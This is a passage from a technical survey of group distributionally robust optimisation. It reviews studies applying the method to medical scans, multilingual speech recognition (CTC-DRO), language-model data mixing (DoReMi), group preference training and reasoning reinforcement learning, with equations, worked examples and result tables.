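In the example, reweighting the population so that 40% of scans are ambiguous gives an accuracy of 81%, the same as the second group's. The mix of scans therefore explains the whole gap.

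However, a poor model can pass this check. If it saw too few ambiguous scans in training and gets only 50% of them right, the second group's accuracy and the reweighted figure both fall to 77%. The check still attributes the whole gap to the mix of scans, even though better training would help.

Which factors to hold constant when comparing a model's performance across groups depends on how the groups differ. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, a model that does not use group membership should find the same share of cases in each, although its overall accuracy may differ. If the disease looks different in each group, comparing patients with the same diagnosis will not remove the gap in performance. Pfohl and colleagues tested their approach on simulated and census data, not on medical images.

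They also warn that comparisons between groups can mislead if the data does not represent the people who will use the system. In the chest-drain study, for example, the patients without a drain most need a detector, but they made up only 20% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set.

Wrong labels are another source of apparent gaps. In the X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues, a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that an automatic system had labelled as showing no abnormality, and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least reliable for the oldest patients, for whom the models also seemed to perform worst. Some of that gap may therefore come from label errors, although other illnesses also make older patients' images harder to interpret.

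### Group weights on small datasets

When a dataset is small, as medical datasets often are, group DRO can put nearly all its weight on one hard group, so that the network learns mainly from a few patients.

A penalty on unequal weights can prevent this. For $m$ groups with losses $\ell_g$, the weights can maximise

$$\sum_g w_g\,\ell_g-\alpha\sum_g w_g\ln(m\,w_g)$$

The second sum is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they become less equal. Each optimal weight is proportional to $e^{\ell_g/\alpha}$. If one group has a loss of 3 and the other seven each have a loss of 0.5, the hardest group gets all the weight without a penalty, 64% with $\alpha=1$ and 33% with $\alpha=2$.

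*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (March 2026) applies a version of this penalty to chest CT scans. One task is to distinguish healthy lungs, COVID-19 and two kinds of lung cancer. The eight groups combine sex with diagnosis, and the smallest, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has five of the 734 training scans. According to the study, the penalty stopped the weights from collapsing onto a single group. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found.

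| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Mean F1 | F1 for women with squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary group DRO) | 0.804 | 0.526 |
| 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 0.787 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.636 |
| 1.0 | 0.787 | 0.316 |

These results are weak evidence for the penalty. The best setting beats ordinary group DRO by only 0.011 on the mean score, three of the other settings score below ordinary group DRO, and the scores show no steady trend across settings. The researchers also used the same 155 validation scans to choose the best setting and to report the results. They do not report the group weights, so we have no direct evidence that the weights collapsed without the penalty or stayed balanced with it.

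A further doubt is that the penalty has no effect on training in the published equations. They add it to the network's loss, where the weights are fixed numbers, so it cannot affect how the network's parameters change. The rule for updating the weights does not include it. If the code follows the equations, the differences between the rows must have some other cause, such as chance.

It is also unclear why the weights would collapse onto the smallest group. In this version of the algorithm, a group's weight shrinks whenever a batch of eight scans contains none from that group. The smallest group has five scans, so with random batches it can appear in at most five of the roughly 92 batches in each pass through the data. Women with adenocarcinoma, who have 125 scans, would appear in about 71. The smallest group's loss would have to be about 14 times as high as theirs for its weight to keep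 up.

The study's other task, detecting COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals, shows how a missing group can distort an evaluation. The validation set contains no COVID-19 scans from one hospital, so even a perfect classifier would have no cases to find there. Every method had an F1 score near zero for COVID-19 at that hospital, but the researchers attribute this to differences in its scanners or procedures.

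## Speech recognisers and language models

Group DRO gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss. This makes sense if a high loss means the model performs badly on that group and could do better. But in speech and text, a group may have a high loss because its recordings are longer or its sentences are less predictable, neither of which training can change. The problem is mostly not visible in classification benchmarks, because each example requires a single answer of the same kind.

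The studies below mainly test whether robust training helps. Several also train models of different sizes, but none retrains a model on a changing user base or compares joint with separate training.

### A high loss that training cannot lower

Suppose group A has a loss of 0.9, which better training could lower to 0.2. Group B has a loss of 2.1, which nothing could lower below 2.0. Group A has far more to gain, but group DRO multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$ at every update, so it favours B. With a step size of 0.5 and equal starting weights, ten updates would give these results if the losses stayed the same:

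| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Lowest achievable loss | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Excess loss | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Weight after ten updates on the loss | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Weight after ten updates on the excess loss | 95% | 5% |

In practice, A's loss would rise as its weight fell. Group DRO would start to shift weight back to A only after A's loss had passed B's, and by then A's loss would have more than doubled. The same problem arose with older hospital patients. Training on the excess loss avoids this problem only if the developer can estimate each group's lowest achievable loss, as was also the case for patients who had taken different tests.

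### Why longer recordings have higher losses

In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in multilingual speech recognition. They trained their models with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which suits recordings whose transcripts don't show when each letter occurs.

The recogniser divides a recording into short frames. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every character and for a blank. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so "cc–aat–" becomes "cat". Many frame sequences give the same text, and the loss adds up the probabilities of all of them:

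$$\ell_{\text{CTC}}=-\log\sum_{Z\in\mathcal{A}(X,Y)}\ \prod_{d=1}^{D}p(z_d\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is a recording with $D$ frames, $Y$ is its transcript, and $\mathcal{A}(X,Y)$ is the set of frame sequences that produce the transcript.

Suppose the transcript is the single letter "a", and in every frame the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.3. With two frames, three sequences produce the right text ("aa", "a–" and "–a"). Their total probability is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72, for a loss of 0.33. With three frames, six sequences produce it, but their total probability is only 0.59 and the loss is 0.52. The longer recording has the higher loss even though the model's probabilities are the same in every frame.

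Bartelds and colleagues found that group DRO gave extra weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, although it was among the languages with the fewest errors. Average recording length differs between languages because the recordings come from different collections. In one of the study's sets of languages, German recordings average 4.8 seconds and Spanish recordings 11.1 seconds.

### Length-matched batches and smoother weights

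CTC-DRO changes group DRO in two ways. First, each training batch contains about 50 seconds of recordings in a single language. The algorithm adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them, which makes a language with many short recordings more comparable to one with a few long ones. It updates the weights only after processing at least one batch from every language.

The other change is a smoother rule for updating the weights:

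$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,\exp\!\big(\eta_q\,\ell_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_{k}q_k\,\exp\!\big(\eta_q\,\ell_k/(q_k+\alpha)\big)}$$

Dividing by $q_g+\alpha$ makes the increase smaller for a language that already has a large weight. The weights stop changing when $\ell_g/(q_g+\alpha)$ is the same for every language. If all $m$ languages keep some weight, this happens at

$$q_g=(1+m\alpha)\,\frac{\ell_g}{\sum_k\ell_k}-\alpha$$

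With $\alpha=0.1$, groups A and B from the earlier example end up with weights of 0.26 and 0.74, so A keeps a substantial share of the weight. With a very large $\alpha$, the method reduces to ordinary group DRO.

B still gets more weight than A, even though A has more to gain. Smoothing limits the harm from incomparable losses but does not make them comparable. Bartelds and colleagues would have preferred excess loss, but they knew of no reliable way to estimate how hard each language is without much more computation.

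### Results on five sets of languages

The researchers took their data from ML-SUPERB 2.0, a benchmark with 141 languages. They randomly drew five sets of six languages, each with two languages on which an existing model made few errors, two on which it made many and two in between. Every language had one hour of training data and ten minutes of test data. They fine-tuned MMS and XLS-R, two models pretrained on unlabelled speech in 1,406 and 128 languages respectively.

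The table shows character error rates as percentages. This rate is the number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct transcript. It can exceed 100%.

| Set and model | Worst language, baseline | Worst language, group DRO | Worst language, CTC-DRO | Average, baseline | Average, group DRO | Average, CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
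| 1, MMS | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| 1, XLS-R | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| 2, MMS | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 | 15.8 | 20.7 | 15.0 |
| 2, XLS-R | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| 3, MMS | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 15.3 |
| 3, XLS-R | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| 4, MMS | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| 4, XLS-R | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 13.7 |
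| 5, MMS | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 24.3 |
| 5, XLS-R | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 23.8 |

CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all ten rows, with a mean of 43.9%, compared with 55.4% for group DRO and 57.0% for the baseline. The baseline also used length-matched batches, so the weighting accounts for CTC-DRO's advantage over it.

Group DRO raised the average error in every row and the worst-language error in four of them. The results for set 5 fit the explanation about length. With MMS, group DRO raised the error rate from 5.4% to 27.6% for German and from 11.1% to 27.0% for English, the two languages with short recordings. The Spanish error rate rose only from 7.2% to 8.4%. The researchers' plot of the XLS-R weights on this set shows that group DRO put almost all the weight on one language for long periods, similar to the concern raised in the CT study about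 its smallest group. With CTC-DRO, only the weights for German and English ever fell below 0.1.

The average error rate can fall even when most languages get worse. With MMS on set 5, CTC-DRO cut the error rate for Japanese from 90.0% to 57.5%, which is still too high for most uses. The error rate rose for all five other languages, including from 30.2% to 39.2% for Hebrew.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the experiment on sets 1 and 3 with four random starting points. On set 1, the mean worst-language error with XLS-R fell from 76.4% to 58.6%. On set 3, it fell by only 0.7 points with MMS and rose by 1.5 points with XLS-R. The comparison also slightly favours the robust methods, because the researchers chose the version of each robust model with the lowest worst-language error on development data, but chose the baseline version by its overall loss.

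Removing either change to group DRO raised the worst-language error on set 5. With MMS, it rose from 57.5% to 84.6% without length matching and to 102.1% without smoothing. The error without smoothing was even higher than with ordinary group DRO, possibly because summed losses are larger than averaged ones and so change the weights faster.

Dividing each loss by the number of frames did not help. On set 1 with MMS, it raised group DRO's worst-language error from 86.6% to 91.5%, and dividing by the length of the transcript raised it to 170.7%. Bartelds and colleagues point out that dividing the loss also makes the model learn less from long recordings, which contain the most information. The experiment therefore does not show whether using the divided loss only to set the group weights would help.

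In a test with more languages (18), CTC-DRO also lowered the error on the worst-performing language by about 9% in relative terms with both models.

### Topics in a language model's training data

Language models have a similar problem, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. Researchers often report a model's perplexity, which is $e$ raised to its average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

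*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that adding training data can make a language model worse on some kinds of text. A model trained on 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When the researchers added nine times as many sentences of news, the perplexity on reviews rose to 43, although the model still trained on all the reviews. Training minimised the average loss, which favoured news because it was more common in the data.

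Topic CVaR automatically sorts the training sentences into ten topics and applies CVaR's $1/\alpha$ limit on upweighting to whole topics instead of single examples. With $\alpha=0.2$, a topic that makes up 10% of the data can get at most 50% of the weight.

To make topics comparable, the method subtracts an estimate of how unpredictable each one is. Ideally, this would be the loss of the best possible model for that topic, but the researchers used the loss of a bigram model, the kind in the 2018 autocomplete study. Bigram models predict poorly, but only the differences between topics matter. If the bigram model's loss were 1.5 too high for every topic, the same topic would still rank worst.

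When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, which reversed about half the increase caused by adding news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, a source that was not in the training data.

Without the bigram correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is less predictable than reviews, and the model did worse on reviews. When DRO could emphasise any set of sentences instead of whole topics, perplexity rose above 80. The hardest sentences were often garbled, which is the same problem with outliers that DORO was meant to solve.

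### Choosing a language model's data with DoReMi

Developers of language models have to decide how much text to take from each source, such as web pages, books and computer code. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to make this decision, treating each source as a group. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on an ordinary mixture of the sources.
2. Train a second small model, called the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and record the average weight of each source during training.
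3. Train a large model in the ordinary way on data drawn in those proportions.

If $L_i$ is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) on source $i$, the second step solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_i q_i\,\big(L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A source gets more weight if the reference model has learned it but the proxy has not. The algorithm computes excess loss for each token and sets negative values to zero.

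The reference loss is only a substitute for the lowest achievable loss and can mislead. Suppose a rare source has a lowest achievable loss of 2.0, but the reference model was trained on so little of it that its loss is 3.0. If the proxy's loss is 3.1, the excess appears to be 0.1 instead of 1.1, and the source still gets little weight. Xie and colleagues found that the choice of reference model matters, and they sometimes repeated the procedure, using each round's weights to train the next reference model. On a collection with eight sources, one round did about as well as sampling all sources equally, and two rounds did about as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

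DoReMi's main experiment used The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. It used models with 280 million parameters to set the proportion of each source in the training data for a model with 8 billion. This took 8% of the compute needed to train the large model. DoReMi raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 11% to 0.4%. The large model's accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than the baseline's, and it reached the baseline's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps.

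Performance improved on all 22 sources, even those with a smaller share of the training data. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable sources both need few examples, which leaves room for more of the data that helps with the other sources.

The table shows log-perplexity, which is the average loss, for the worst source and for the average source:

| Model | Worst source | Average |
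|---|---|---|
| 280 million parameters, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 |
| 1 billion, default mixture | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| 8 billion, default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| 8 billion, DoReMi mixture | 1.46 | 1.40 |

With the default mixture, the worst source was 0.07 above the average at every model size. DoReMi reduced this gap only to 0.06. Nearly all of its benefit was shared by every source, so it is useful more for choosing data than for closing gaps.

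Group DRO also became less useful for training the model itself as size increased. At 280 million parameters, the proxy had a slightly lower worst-source loss than an ordinary model of the same size (2.33 vs. 2.39). At 1 billion parameters, the proxy's loss was higher (2.11 vs. 1.94). Xie and colleagues suspect this happened because the method multiplies losses by weights instead of drawing more data from highly weighted sources.

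### Later tests of DoReMi

Other researchers have had mixed results with DoReMi. In *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1 billion parameters on The Pile. Average perplexity was 0.7% worse with DoReMi's published weights than with the default mixture, but 2.6% better than the default after the weights were recomputed for the new models' tokenizer, which splits text differently.

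That second result is close to the original DoReMi result at 1 billion parameters, where average log-perplexity fell from 1.87 to 1.83. This is a drop of about 4% in perplexity, compared with about 21% at 8 billion. The recomputed weights also behaved as expected from worst-case training, since DoReMi's mixture was neither best nor worst on 17 of the 22 sources among the four mixtures that Albalak and colleagues tested.

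In *Aioli* (2024), DoReMi had higher average perplexity than a simple stratified sampling baseline on three of six collections of text. The largest difference was 6.9 points, on a collection where the baseline had a perplexity of 41.6. One of the three collections was SlimPajama, but in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), DoReMi did better than uniform sampling on SlimPajama, with a perplexity of 3.30 compared with 4.13. A simpler method that weights sources by their current loss reached 3.10.

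*DataFlex* (2026) also found an improvement on SlimPajama, where DoReMi lowered the overall log-perplexity of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 3.409 to 3.358. DoReMi also beat a fixed mixture on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its best score was 26%, compared with 25% for guessing.

These tests mostly compare averages over sources, so they are better evidence of how well DoReMi chooses data than of whether it protects the worst source. They also suggest that developers should recompute the weights for their own model and data.

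### Groups that want different answers

In the cases discussed so far, every group wants the same thing from a model, such as an accurate transcript. But when developers train a chatbot on people's preferences, groups may disagree about which answer is better.

A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The loss is

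$$\ell=-\log\sigma(M),\qquad M=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The margin $M$ measures how far training has moved the model $\pi$ from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, towards the preferred answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the margin into a probability.

Suppose 80% of people belong to a group that prefers answer 1, and 20% to a group that prefers answer 2. Training to minimise average loss gives answer 1 a preference probability of 80%, so the loss is 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Training to minimise the worst group's loss gives each answer a probability of 50%, so the loss is 0.69 for both groups. This even split may not suit either group, since each prefers one of the answers.

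*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this compromise by adding the group's name or description to the prompt. The model can then learn a different answer for each group, and the robust objective protects groups that have little data or are harder to learn. Unlike the photograph models trained with group DRO, which never received the group label, this model needs it as input, so the developer has to know a user's group when the model is in use.

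Ramesh and colleagues apply group DRO to the DPO loss. They prove that the resulting problem has an equilibrium if training changes only the model's last layer and the starting model treats all answers as equally likely. They also fine-tuned language models on global opinion data from different groups. Compared with ordinary preference training, their method significantly improved results for the worst-performing groups, reduced the imbalance in losses between groups and predicted preferences more accurately. They acknowledge that protecting the worst group may lower average performance, and they explore an objective that balances the two.

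Preference losses also may not be comparable across groups, because people within a group may disagree. If a group is split 60 to 40 on every question, no model can get its loss below 0.67, while the limit for a group split 95 to 5 is 0.20. The objective does not subtract these limits, so training may concentrate on a divided group even when the model can improve little on it.

### Shifts inside groups

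In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (October 2026) extended this method to changes within groups. Their uncertainty set allows changes at three levels: the mix of groups, the prompts within a group, and people's preferences between the same two answers.

To allow for different prompts, the algorithm shifts their numerical representations, as the two-level method does with photographs. To allow for different preferences, it assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels could be reversed. For a margin $M$, the worst case is

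$$-\log\sigma(M)+\rho\,\max(M,0)$$

Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by increasing the margin. With the extra term, the best margin is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for any $\rho$ below one half. For $\rho=0.05$ it is 2.94, which corresponds to a preference probability of 95%, so training stops increasing the model's confidence at a level that allows for possible errors.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset of texts labelled by emotion, with simulated preferences. They created six groups by clustering similar prompts and answers. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, where accuracy is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. Ramesh and colleagues' method is a special case of the version that protects only against changes in the mix of groups.

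| Change between training and test | Ordinary DPO | Groups only | Prompts only | All three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Mix of groups | 76.2% | 76.8% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Prompts | 77.0% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 82.6% |
| Preferences | 78.2% | 79.2% | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| All of these | 76.4% | 76.1% | 79.7% | 79.9% |

Protecting groups alone changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 points, and the changes were smaller with a Llama model. Most of the full method's advantage came from varying the prompts, which helped even when the training and test data did not differ in distribution. The advantage may therefore come partly from ordinary regularisation. Because the groups were clusters of similar text, the experiment is weak evidence about groups of people who want different things.

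### Reasoning problems sorted by difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) extended group DRO to reasoning models in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers are correct. Their groups are mathematics problems sorted by how often the model currently solves them, so problems change groups as the model improves.

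The researchers measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. Group DRO raised this rate over standard training by a relative 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The method therefore works at these sizes, but the groups do not correspond to any population of users, so the gains do not show that the models serve people more equally.

Training put most of the extra weight on problems of intermediate difficulty, rather than on those the model solved least often. In this kind of training, a model learns from differences between its attempts at the same problem, so it learns almost nothing from a problem it always fails.
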